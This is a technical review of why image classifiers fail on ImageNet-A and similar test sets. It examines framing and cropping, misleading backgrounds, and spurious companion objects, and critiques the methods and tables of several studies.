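Taesiri and colleagues measured how many photographs a classifier could get right if someone chose the best crop of each one. They resized each photograph to 36 scales, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and cropped a 224-pixel square around each of nine points at every scale, which gives 324 crops. Large scales zoom in on part of the photograph, while small ones shrink the whole photograph and fill the rest of the square with black. They counted a photograph as correct if at least one crop got the right label, so this best-of-many-crops accuracy is an upper bound.

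They also reported the figure for 36 crops, which a program chose from the 324 for each network and dataset. At each step, the program added the crop that let the network correctly classify the most remaining photographs.

| Model | One standard crop (%) | Best of 36 crops (%) | Best of 324 crops (%) | Most confident answer from zoomed-in crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.75 | 31.37 | 42.23 | 4.65 |
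| ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 55.68 | 66.68 | 16.11 |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.64 | 68.43 | 78.03 | 24.69 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28 | 97.16 | 98.45 | 76.57 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 18.00 | 100.00 | |

The last row of the table shows why the figures for 324 crops mean little. Guessing 36 different labels out of 200 will include the right one 18% of the time, and 324 guesses are enough to cover every label. Even random guessing with repeats allowed would include the right label about 80% of the time in 324 tries, more than ResNet-50's 66.68%. Only the comparison at 36 crops is informative, and there ResNet-50's 55.68% is about three times the rate from guessing.

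The 55.68% still overstates what a classifier could do alone, because the program chose the 36 crops by checking which ones worked on ImageNet-A. The last column is closer. Taesiri and colleagues gave each network a fixed set of zoomed-in crops, which they had chosen using ImageNet photographs, and took the single most confident answer. ResNet-50 reached 16.11%. The gap between 16% and 56% is roughly the accuracy gained by knowing which crop to trust. The same rule lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.75% to 73.24%, and CLIP's from 75.03% to 70.01%.

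Much of the gain needs no search. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every photograph and kept a single central crop, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. This works because the objects in ImageNet-A are mostly in the middle. With crops around the central point alone, at whatever scale worked best, ResNet-50 classified 46.49% of the photographs correctly, compared with 21.17% to 27.61% for each of the other eight points. On ImageNet with corrected labels, accuracy varied by at most about 2 percentage points, whichever of the nine points the crops were centred on, probably because the objects are large enough to appear in most crops.

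The typical problem in ImageNet-A is a small object in the middle of a large scene, and off-centre objects seem to explain few of the failures. Taesiri and colleagues point out that a model can therefore improve its score by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting any better at recognising unusual objects.

Zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of all five networks trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was most accurate at the standard scale and got worse when the picture was zoomed in or out. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP already concentrates on the relevant part of the picture, so zooming in only removes useful surroundings. That would explain the result, but so would CLIP relying heavily on context and having better information about it.

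### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues then ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on all 324 crops of each picture in ImageNet-A, five other test sets and six kinds of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, and kept the 13,925 pictures for which it misclassified every crop. They removed 295 unusable pictures, such as entirely black images, and another 2,280 after students checked 3,133 with doubtful labels. They also dropped 370 from classes that overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10,980 pictures make up ImageNet-Hard.

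CLIP classifies 98.45% of ImageNet-A correctly with the best crop of each photograph, so at most about 116 of the 7,500 photographs can be in ImageNet-Hard. We can therefore learn little about ImageNet-A from ImageNet-Hard, but it shows how classifiers perform on images that CLIP gets wrong even with the best crop. ResNet-50 scored 14.74% on it and ViT-B/32 scored 18.52%. The best result was 39.00%, from EfficientNet-L2, which takes images of 800 by 800 pixels.

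Taesiri and colleagues noticed that networks with larger inputs tended to do better, but resolution may not be the reason, since EfficientNet-L2 is also a very large network. Sharpening the pictures with an image generator lowered EfficientNet-L2's score to 28.42%. As with ImageNet-A, keeping only the pictures that classifiers get wrong also collects bad labels. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong or doubtful after checking.

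### Finding the crop automatically

In one test, automatic zooming improved an ordinary ResNet-50 much less than cropping by hand does. Taesiri and colleagues used MEMO, a method that adjusts a network's weights for each test photograph to make its average prediction over 16 altered copies more confident. With random zoomed-in crops as the copies, the network's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.00% to 1.31%, compared with 25.17% for hand crops. A ResNet-50 with a more elaborate training procedure went from 7.97% to 13.61% with MEMO.

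Later methods usually find the object in a separate step. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) uses a detector that marks objects without naming them, then classifies the object and the full picture separately, so that the surroundings can contribute to the answer without outweighing the object. Such a detector can't determine which of several objects the label refers to, so the method has to choose among the candidates.

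Some published results avoid this difficulty by using the ground truth. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) also classifies the object separately, but on ImageNet-like data it prompts the detector with the true class. The classifier isn't given that class. *FAVE* keeps small crops at their original size instead of enlarging them, and on ImageNet it also uses the ground truth to select the crop, in both training and testing. Such results, like those from hand crops, show what a classifier could do with good framing, but not that it can find the framing.

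Another approach hides parts of the picture instead of cropping it. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) tested a masking method on ImageNet-A and on ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Without masking, the classifier labelled a picture of a jaybird pasted onto a beach "sea lion".

Tight cropping can also lower accuracy. Volkov and colleagues drew new boxes around objects in the ImageNet validation set and tested eight models on a crop of the largest object in each picture. All eight were less accurate than on the full pictures, by amounts ranging from 5.6 points for Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, to 11.0 points for EfficientNet-L2. When they counted a picture as correct if the model classified any of its object crops correctly, every model scored 0.2 to 6.3 points higher than on the full pictures, but this measure again allows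 several attempts per picture.

The same operation adds 11 to 29 points on ImageNet-A but subtracts 6 to 11 on ordinary photographs. Filtering explains at least part of the difference, because it removed most of the photographs whose surroundings indicated the right class.

Cropping also creates a mismatch with training, since these classifiers learned from full photographs. *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) measured this in CLIP's features. Tighter crops made pictures of the same class more alike, which should make them easier to classify, but moved the class average away from that of the uncropped pictures. A classifier that learned the old averages may then do worse on the crops.

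### Well-framed photographs that classifiers still get wrong

Framing can't explain all the errors on ImageNet-A. Even in its best run, with the surroundings removed and the objects at double size, ResNet-50 got 73% of the photographs wrong. Some of these may show too little to identify the object. When Li and colleagues made ImageNet-A-Plus, the harder subset on which they tested people, they left out objects that filled less than an eighth of the share of the frame that is normal for their class in ImageNet. Judging by ResNet-50's score on the hand crops, this removed about 2,200 photographs that the model would still have got wrong.

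They cropped the other 3,286 photographs so that the object filled its normal share of the frame, which is 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox. Better framing helped less on these than on the full set, as expected for photographs that had already survived one round of cropping. Accuracy rose from 5.23% on the original versions to 13.39% for ResNeXt-101, and from 35.48% to 49.57% for EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp.

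That was the best result for a network, but it was still 27 to 30 percentage points below the two volunteers' scores of 76.7% and 79.5%, on photographs where the object was neither small nor off-centre.

Li and colleagues attribute this gap to variation in the objects themselves, such as unusual angles and partly hidden objects. Their ResNet-50 labelled a chameleon "lynx" and a red fox "flamingo", which they explain by the animals' unusual shapes in those pictures. It also labelled a monarch butterfly "apron", perhaps because of a piece of gauze above it.

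## Backgrounds that point to the wrong class

Cropping a photograph to its object often corrects a classifier's answer, but the improvement doesn't show whether the background was misleading or just cluttered, because cropping removes everything around the object. A misleading background is evidence for another class, as pasture is for "cow", while clutter makes the object harder to recognise without favouring any class.

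Misleading backgrounds and clutter cause errors in different ways in a network like ResNet-50, which averages the scores from 49 positions. If 40 positions of pasture each slightly favour "cow", together they add strong evidence for that class. Forty positions of household mess may favour 40 different classes, each of which gains very little. Clutter does harm mainly next to the object, where the network's filters mix the object's pixels with those around it. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by replacing the background with a busy one typical of the object's own class, which should fix an error caused by a misleading background but not one caused by clutter.

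### How training rewards a background cue

Training strengthens a weight that responds to the background as readily as one that responds to the object, and the update rule shows when it does so. For a single photograph, and leaving out refinements such as momentum, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the weight from feature $k$ to class $c$ by

$$\Delta w_{ck} = \eta\,(t_c - p_c)\,\bar f_k$$

where $\bar f_k$ is the feature's average over the 49 positions, $p_c$ is the network's confidence in class $c$, and $t_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others.

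Suppose feature $k$ responds to open water. In an underwater photograph of a stingray, $\bar f_k$ is large, and the step raises the weight from water to "stingray" as long as the network's confidence in "stingray" is below 1. A photograph of a sailing boat lowers the same weight, but only in proportion to the network's confidence in "stingray". Over the whole collection, these increases and decreases cancel once water no longer helps predict the label beyond what the other features do. Water therefore tends to get a positive weight if it is a useful clue on average.

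A training update is largest when the network gives the correct class a low probability, for example because a stingray is blurred or half buried. In those photographs the water may be the best clue available. ImageNet's test photographs come from the same kind of search as its training photographs, so the water usually helps there too and raises top-1 accuracy.

### Stingrays out of water

Li and colleagues found that the stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, whereas some in ImageNet-A lie on a shore or sediment, or appear in the air. They also saw more clutter in ImageNet-A, including unrelated objects such as a digital clock.

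To find which parts of the pictures led to errors, Grad-CAM was run on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-A photographs using a ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50. The network classified 6 of them correctly. In about 70% of the other 94, or roughly 66 photographs, the area highlighted for the predicted label didn't overlap the object at all, as judged by eye.

The network classified a stingray as "volcano" with 87.8% confidence, against 3% for "stingray", and the map covered the ground around the animal. It labelled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" with 72.8% confidence, and a garter snake next to some stones "stone wall" with 32.2%. "Stone wall" describes the stones fairly well, so such errors can come from a background that resembles one of the 1,000 classes, as well as from one that usually appears with another class.

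These maps would look much the same whether the background misled the network or the network simply failed to recognise the object. Suppose a stingray is tiny or photographed from an odd angle, so that its part of the image adds little to the score of any class. The top class must then get its score from the rest of the picture, and the map will miss the animal even if the background is only weak evidence for any class. The study also lacks a comparison group, because six correct answers are too few to show how often the map misses the object when the network is right.

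Li and colleagues also drew maps for the true label, and these often highlighted the animal. This suggests that the network had some evidence for "stingray" in the right place but that the background outweighed it. However, a map for any class marks the positions that contribute most to that class's score, even if the contributions are small.

Researchers can't tell what caused an error from a heat map alone, even when the map covers the object. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues looked at heat maps from a ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in other styles. The model sometimes gave a wrong label even though the map was on the object, and they suspect that it relied too much on shape. In their example, a sea urchin with its shadow resembles an acorn. To find out whether the background caused an error, researchers have to change the background.

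### Swapping backgrounds within and across classes

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped the backgrounds of photographs in ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They used a program to cut out each object along its outline, then pasted it onto the background of another photograph. To remove the original object from a background, they covered its bounding box with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the same picture.

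In a test set called Mixed-Same, each object is pasted onto the background of a random photograph from its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, so it provides no information about the right label. Both sets have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, which Xiao and colleagues call the background gap, measures the effect of the background's class.

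They tested networks trained on all of ImageNet and networks trained only on the nine broad classes. The table gives their results for ResNet-50.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet (%) | Trained on the nine classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background from the same class (Mixed-Same) | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Background from a random class (Mixed-Rand) | 76.3 | 75.6 |
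| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Background only, object covered | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The ImageNet-trained network lost 13.9 percentage points of accuracy when its objects moved to another background of the same class, and 6.0 more when the class of the background was random. Accuracy was therefore 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand, the set with random backgrounds, than on the unmodified photographs, but misleading backgrounds account for only 6.0 of those points. Across the networks tested, this additional loss was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes.

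Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet training makes networks less dependent on backgrounds. They suspected that telling 1,000 narrow classes apart forces a network to rely on the object. But training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, and adding training photographs hardly changed it.

The gap on ImageNet-9 may be smaller than the gap on the full task, because a network that mistakes a pug for a poodle still gets credit for "dog". Fatima and colleagues tested a network that had to choose among 1,000 classes, and its accuracy fell 19 to 30 points when they changed the background. They had no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so that drop includes any effect of a poor match between object and scene.

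Backgrounds alone also carry a good deal of information about the class. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained only on pictures with the object removed scored around 40–50% on both background-only and unmodified test images, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy comes from the object, because the covered area reveals its size. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

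They also tested whether networks rely on backgrounds because backgrounds are associated with labels in the training photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet-9 scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. Another, trained on objects with random backgrounds, scored 71.3% and 71.5%, so the gap disappeared. But on unmodified photographs it scored 73.2%, against 86.0% for the first network. Part of that difference presumably comes from training on pasted pictures and testing on natural ones, and part from losing a useful clue.

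### The worst background and the usual one

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. Like best-of-many-crops accuracy, this figure comes from many attempts per object, so it is weak evidence of how often such backgrounds occur. But some backgrounds worked on many objects. One taken from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

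The original background rarely caused errors. For about 3% of the photographs, the network gave the full picture and the background alone the same wrong label, but classified the object correctly on a random background. For about 35%, it classified the full photograph correctly but the object incorrectly on a random background. The 35% probably overstates the network's reliance on background, because cutting and pasting causes some errors by itself.

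In ordinary photographs, the background helps the classifier far more often than it hurts. This agrees with the finding that unusual backgrounds are not over-represented among ordinary ImageNet errors. ImageNet-A differs because its filter removed most of the photographs in which the background helps.

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks were also better at classifying pictures from the background alone. But accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose faster, and the background gap tended to shrink.

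### Animals in unfamiliar places

Pasted pictures look artificial, but classifiers can also fail on real photographs taken in new settings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with a commercial image tagger that gave "cow" 99% confidence for cows on an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

For a larger test, they used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. They took 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest and used pictures from ten of them to further train Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They then tested it on pictures from the same places on other days and from nine new places.

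The network's error was 19.06% at places in its training data and 41.04% at new ones. The cameras at each place photograph a particular mix of species, so recognising a certain bush or slope helps the network identify the animal there but not elsewhere.

The background can't be the only reason, though. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested the network on pictures cropped to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones. The error at new places was still 2.4 times as high as at familiar ones. The remaining gap could come from the little background left in the crops, or from differences in lighting, camera type or viewing angle.

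More pictures from the same ten places would not have helped much. Accuracy on crops from new places was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

Detectors coped better. Their mean average precision fell from about 77 to about 71 on single frames.

### CounterAnimal and the trouble with natural photographs

Classifiers trained on web captions also depend on the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected iNaturalist photographs of animals, removed the unclear ones and labelled each background by hand as snow, grass, sky and so on. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they put photographs with one background in an easy group and those with another in a hard group. The resulting set, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

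A CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees, and 56.9% of dung beetles on earth but 17.0% of those on a hand.

Wang and colleagues used that model to build the set. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, then used the background with the highest accuracy as the easy one and the background with the lowest as the hard one. The model's overall drop of 30.2 points is therefore partly a result of this selection. CLIP models of the same design trained on other data dropped by 22 to 24 points, and those with a larger design dropped by 9 to 18, so the effect isn't limited to the model used to build the set.

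Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet-trained classifiers are less sensitive than CLIP to these particular changes in background. CLIP may learn different associations from web captions than those classifiers learn from ImageNet's labels, so its high score on ImageNet-A is weak evidence that it ignores backgrounds.

The easy and hard photographs differ in more than background. A vulture in the sky probably has its wings spread, whereas one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden by branches. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined CLIP's errors by masking regions of each picture and measuring how the model's answer changed. It attributes the drops on CounterAnimal to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species, rather than mainly to the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, masked the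 backgrounds in CounterAnimal and found that a gap of about 10% or 6% remained between the easy and hard groups for some CLIP models.

CounterAnimal shows that CLIP models do worse on animals photographed in certain settings. It can't show how much of the drop comes from the setting itself, because the photographers didn't hold anything else constant.

### Editing the background and keeping the object

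ImageNet-E avoids this problem by keeping the object's own pixels and generating a new background around them. Li, Chen and colleagues started with 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals and generated the backgrounds with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. They could steer the model towards backgrounds that make a classifier fail, or towards simple or complex ones, measuring complexity by the total strength of the spatial frequencies in the picture.

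The control edit added noise to each picture and removed it again without steering the generator, so any drop in accuracy on these pictures comes from the editing itself. The table shows how many points of accuracy ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, a newer and larger convolutional network, lost with each kind of edit.

| Edit | ResNet-50 drop (points) | ConvNeXt-B drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no steering | 1.97 | 0.69 |
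| Simpler background | 7.30 | 3.75 |
| More complex background | 13.35 | 4.86 |
| Random background | 13.34 | 6.04 |
| Background steered to cause errors | 29.92 | 16.49 |

Complex backgrounds lowered the tested models' accuracy by 9.23 points on average. Li, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that most classifiers are sensitive to background changes.

The simpler backgrounds help separate the effect of clutter from the effect of losing useful context. Although they are less cluttered than the complex ones, they still lowered ResNet-50's accuracy about 5 points more than the control did, probably because the original surroundings had supported the right answer. The complex backgrounds lowered it by another 6 points, which is a rough estimate of the effect of clutter. That estimate probably includes some misleading evidence, since a complex background may happen to contain patterns that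 resemble some class. Altering the background to mislead the classifier lowered accuracy more than twice as much as making it complex.

These photographs were easy, since ResNet-50 classified 92.69% of them correctly before any editing. The drops in accuracy might be different for photographs that are already difficult.

Li, Chen and colleagues also tried to use the result to improve a ResNet-50. During training, they randomly swapped the backgrounds of the 8,781 photographs that had object outlines, under 1% of ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet and from 6.5% to 9.4% on ImageNet-A. The trend that Taori and colleagues found would predict a gain of about 12 points or more on ImageNet-A, so the network is no more resistant to those photographs than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. The experiment is a weak test of background training because so few pictures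 were altered.

### The worst pairing of objects and backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues searched for a harmful background for each picture, and such a search can pick up quirks of one photograph and one network. In the preprint *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Karl Li (2026) looked for combinations of object and background that mislead classifiers in general, such as trucks at sea.

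He cut out 100 examples each of eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from the COCO photographs. He pasted every object, at a fixed size, onto one background of each kind, which made 6,400 pictures. He tested 40 networks trained for ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies between 63.1% and 88.9%. For each picture, he added up a network's confidences over the ImageNet classes that belong to each kind of object and took the kind with the highest total as the answer, so guessing would score 12.5%.

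A pairing gives each kind of object a different kind of background. With eight of each, there are $8! = 40{,}320$ pairings. Karl Li sorted the networks by accuracy into neighbouring pairs and sent one of each pair to a selection half and the other to an evaluation half by coin flip. For each object $f$ and background $b$, he calculated the selection half's average change in accuracy from the same objects on flat grey, $e(f,b)$. He then chose the pairing $\pi$ that minimises the sum of these changes:

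$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{f} e(f, \pi(f))$$

The evaluation half was not used to make this choice. Its accuracy on the worst pairing is compared with its average accuracy on 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds, so any difference must come from which object is paired with which background.

Pasting alone could also change a network's answers. To test this, Karl Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and compared the result with the original picture. He excluded any evaluation network whose number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by more than 8. Eighteen of the 20 networks passed on the first set of photographs. The check measures only the net change, so a network could pass if pasting caused about as many new errors as it fixed.

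On the photographs used to choose the pairing, accuracy fell from 49.8% on random pairings to 42.4% on the worst one. But the worst of 40,320 pairings will look bad partly by luck. After allowing for this, Karl Li could be confident only of a drop of 1.3 points, less than the 3-point minimum he had set in advance.

He therefore repeated the test on 1,600 new photographs with the pairing fixed. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7% for the 14 networks that passed the paste-back check on these photographs. The lower bound on this 6.6-point drop is 4.2 points, above the 3-point threshold. The drop is nearly the same across all 20 evaluation networks, so the exclusions didn't cause it. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points on a third set of photographs.

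The effect of a background varied greatly between objects. These are the changes in accuracy, compared with a grey background, for the selection half on the first set of photographs.

| Background | Airplane (points) | Truck (points) | Dog (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | −4.2 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| Sky | −5.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Concrete wall | −26.9 | −14.8 | −1.6 |
| Snow | −30.2 | −10.9 | +0.4 |
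| Sea | −36.5 | −21.4 | +0.4 |
| Tree | −39.4 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Grass | −44.1 | −18.9 | +0.3 |
| Building | −51.3 | −6.5 | −2.1 |

Accuracy on airplanes barely fell against sky and clouds but dropped by 27 to 51 points on every other background. The flat grey baseline looks rather like an overcast sky, so it may favour airplanes and exaggerate these losses. Accuracy on dogs hardly changed on any background, possibly because ImageNet includes many dog breeds. This gives "dog" many classes to draw confidence from and gives networks a lot of training on the details of dogs.

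The worst pairing put airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. On the new photographs, accuracy was 22.9 points lower for airplanes and 13.9 points lower for trucks than with random pairings. Together, these two classes account for about 70% of the total drop, and cats on grass and buses on concrete walls account for most of the rest. Accuracy for cars on clouds was slightly higher than on random backgrounds. When Karl Li removed airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea and chose again, the worst remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. Because the drop depends so heavily on two combinations, it may change a good deal with a different choice of objects.

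The drop was largest for the networks with the lowest ImageNet accuracy. It was also larger for networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000-class set (7.2 points) than for five trained on additional data (4.6 points).

Pairing whole categories of objects and backgrounds transferred better than matching individual pictures. Karl Li matched each object to a specific background, choosing the matches to do the most overall damage on the selection half. On the new photographs, these matches did 3.7 points less damage than the category pairing. The harm that different classifiers share seems to come more from the kind of background than from the details of a particular picture.

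The most harmful combinations of object and background are not always unusual. The sea appears in only 2% of COCO's truck photographs, but buildings appear in 37% of its airplane photographs. Airplanes may appear near buildings less often in ImageNet than in COCO. If they don't, the networks were trained on many such photographs and still gave the building more weight than the airplane.

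## Other objects and typical scenes in the picture

Buildings and the sea were the most harmful backgrounds in Karl Li's pairings. Photographs also contain separate objects, such as the feeder a hummingbird drinks from or the skier standing on a pair of skis. These objects can mislead a classifier just as a background can. But if one of them is on the classifier's list of labels, an answer that looks like a mistake may correctly name that object.

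### How a label absorbs a companion

Classifiers have labeled a feeder "hummingbird", snow "shovel" and a dumpster "garbage truck". Hendrycks and colleagues attribute such errors to training, which associates the whole image with one label, so a classifier can learn to treat anything that often appears with the object as part of the class.

A classifier can learn to rely on a companion object that appears in only a minority of a class's pictures. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a feeder in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training photographs and part of one in another 15%. How rarely the companion appears under other labels seems to matter more, because training lowers the weight from the companion to the class only on photographs with other labels. ImageNet has no class for feeders, and Neuhaus and colleagues report that feeders appear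 only in its hummingbird pictures, so the network has no training example of a feeder without the bird. Snow should be a weaker cue for "shovel", because it also appears with skis and snowmobiles, which have their own classes.

When a classifier has learned to treat one object as evidence for another that often appears with it, it can make two errors. It may report an object when only its usual companion is there, or miss the object when the companion is absent, because the score lacks the companion's usual contribution. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of kitchens, which may report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only a microwave, and fail to recognise a microwave outdoors.

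### Feeders without hummingbirds

To find companions that trigger a label by themselves, Neuhaus and colleagues split each class score into parts. For each class $c$, they took the products $w_{ck}\bar f_k$ that ResNet-50 adds up to get the score, and used principal component analysis to find the directions $v_l$ along which these products vary most among the class's training photographs. If $m_{ck}$ is the class average of $w_{ck}\bar f_k$, the score of a photograph $x$ becomes

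$$z_c(x) = \text{constant}_c + \sum_{l} \alpha_{cl}(x), \qquad \alpha_{cl}(x) = \Big(\sum_k v_{lk}\Big)\sum_k v_{lk}\big(w_{ck}\bar f_k(x) - m_{ck}\big)$$

Each $\alpha_{cl}$ is one direction's contribution to the score, and a direction often corresponds to a group of similar photographs. For "hummingbird", one direction corresponded to the photographs with feeders.

Neuhaus and colleagues then generated a picture for each of the 128 most variable directions, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels within a fixed budget to make $\alpha_{cl}$ as large as possible. This works only with a network trained to resist adversarial changes, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. For each class, they kept the ten directions whose pictures got the highest confidence. A researcher marked a direction as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than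 the class object, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_{cl}$ all showed the same thing, and Grad-CAM mostly highlighted it. The work took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained, including graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs with the cue but without the object. They sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages by $\alpha_{cl}$ and searched the top of the list. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 photographs in which two people agreed that the cue was present and the class object absent, and they named the collection Spurious ImageNet. They kept only photographs for which at least two of four classifiers predicted the absent class, so a classifier's error rate on them is a poor estimate of how often feeders in general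 cause this mistake.

A small test gives a better idea of how often such objects mislead a classifier, because no model helped choose the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of feeders without hummingbirds, canal-side buildings without gondolas and American flags without flagpoles. Their network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole", for a total of 21 out of 30. However, the test covers only three classes, and the network is weak (57.4% accuracy on ImageNet) and is the same one used to find the spurious features.

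Stronger classifiers make the same mistakes on Spurious ImageNet. A ConvNeXt-L trained on a larger collection and fine-tuned on ImageNet labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". All 75 hockey pictures without a puck got the label "puck". The puck is often tiny or out of sight in ImageNet's own puck photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to recognise hockey players and the edge of the rink instead.

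Each network's score is the chance that it gives the class higher confidence on a real photograph of the class than on a photograph with only the cue. A score of 1 means the network always ranks the real object higher, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The table gives the average over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, including bird feeder, flag and eucalyptus.

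| Network | Trained on the 1,000 classes | Trained on ImageNet-21k, then on the 1,000 classes | Trained on ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |

All three networks do better after training on ImageNet-21k, which is consistent with missing labels being part of the problem. Once "bird feeder" is a class, training on photographs of feeders can lower the weight from feeders to "hummingbird". But ImageNet-21k also has many more photographs, so the improvement could come from the added labels, the extra photographs, or both. Separate labels also don't always help. ImageNet-21k has classes for both flags and flagpoles, and the networks trained on it still confuse them.

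The scores look better than the answers because a model can rank the real object higher and still label an image by the cue. For example, the ConvNeXt-L that labelled most of the handwriting "quill" scores 0.93 on the quill class.

### When the answer is really wrong

A hummingbird feeder on its own has no correct label among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so any label the network gives it is wrong. ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure this problem, because the test photographs are supposed to show one of the classes. The problem would matter to someone using the classifier to find hummingbirds in pictures from a garden camera.

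Some of the feeder photographs also show bees. "Bee" is an ImageNet class, so labeling these photographs "hummingbird" is a clear error, as is labeling a grasshopper among leaves "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues describe a similar problem with jets of water, which appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains. Jets are more common in the fireboat training pictures, and the network labels many fountains "fireboat".

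In other pictures, a second object is also a valid answer. If a photograph labelled "mouse" also shows a computer keyboard, the answer "computer keyboard" counts as an error even though it describes the picture correctly. This must be common on ImageNet, where many pictures have several valid labels.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-A's classes and photographs so that wrong answers would be real errors. Each correctly labelled photograph shows an object from the set's 200 classes, so a classifier that answers "hummingbird" because the picture contains a feeder has still failed to recognise the labelled object.

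### Skis without a skier

Singh and colleagues avoided the one-label problem by training a ResNet-50 to judge separately whether each of 171 kinds of object and material is present in a picture. They used COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs labeled with those kinds. The model can therefore correctly label the same picture both "person" and "skis".

For each object category, researchers looked for the companion category whose absence lowered the network's confidence most. Using photographs that contain the object, they divided the network's average confidence when the companion was present by its average when the companion was absent. The ratio was 1.8 for cups and dining tables, 7.4 for skateboards and people, and 339 for baseball gloves and people. They then tested the 20 categories that depended most on a companion, both with and without it.

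The measure is mean average precision, as for detectors, but the network doesn't have to place boxes. For each category, the score is higher when the network is more confident that the category is present in pictures that contain it than in pictures that don't.

| Category | Usual companion | Without companion | With companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | person | 2.8 | 91.5 |
| Skateboard | person | 14.8 | 91.3 |
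| Microwave | oven | 35.3 | 60.9 |
| Keyboard | mouse | 44.6 | 85.0 |
| Average of all 20 | | 24.5 | 66.2 |

Several things inflate this gap. Singh and colleagues deliberately picked categories in which a network depended on the companion. Average precision also tends to be lower for rare things, because a few false alarms can outrank the handful of real examples. COCO-Stuff has 2,209 pictures of skis with a person but only 29 without. The photographs also differ in other ways, since skateboards without riders appear from more varied angles and some microwaves without ovens are tiny.

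Training photographs that show an object with its usual companions are still useful. When Singh and colleagues removed them, the average score without companions rose only to 28.4, while the score with companions fell from 66.2 to 28.7. When they instead reserved half of the network's features for learning from photographs of the object alone, the score without companions rose to 28.8 and the score with companions stayed at 66.0. For skis without their companions, the score rose from 2.8 to 27.0.

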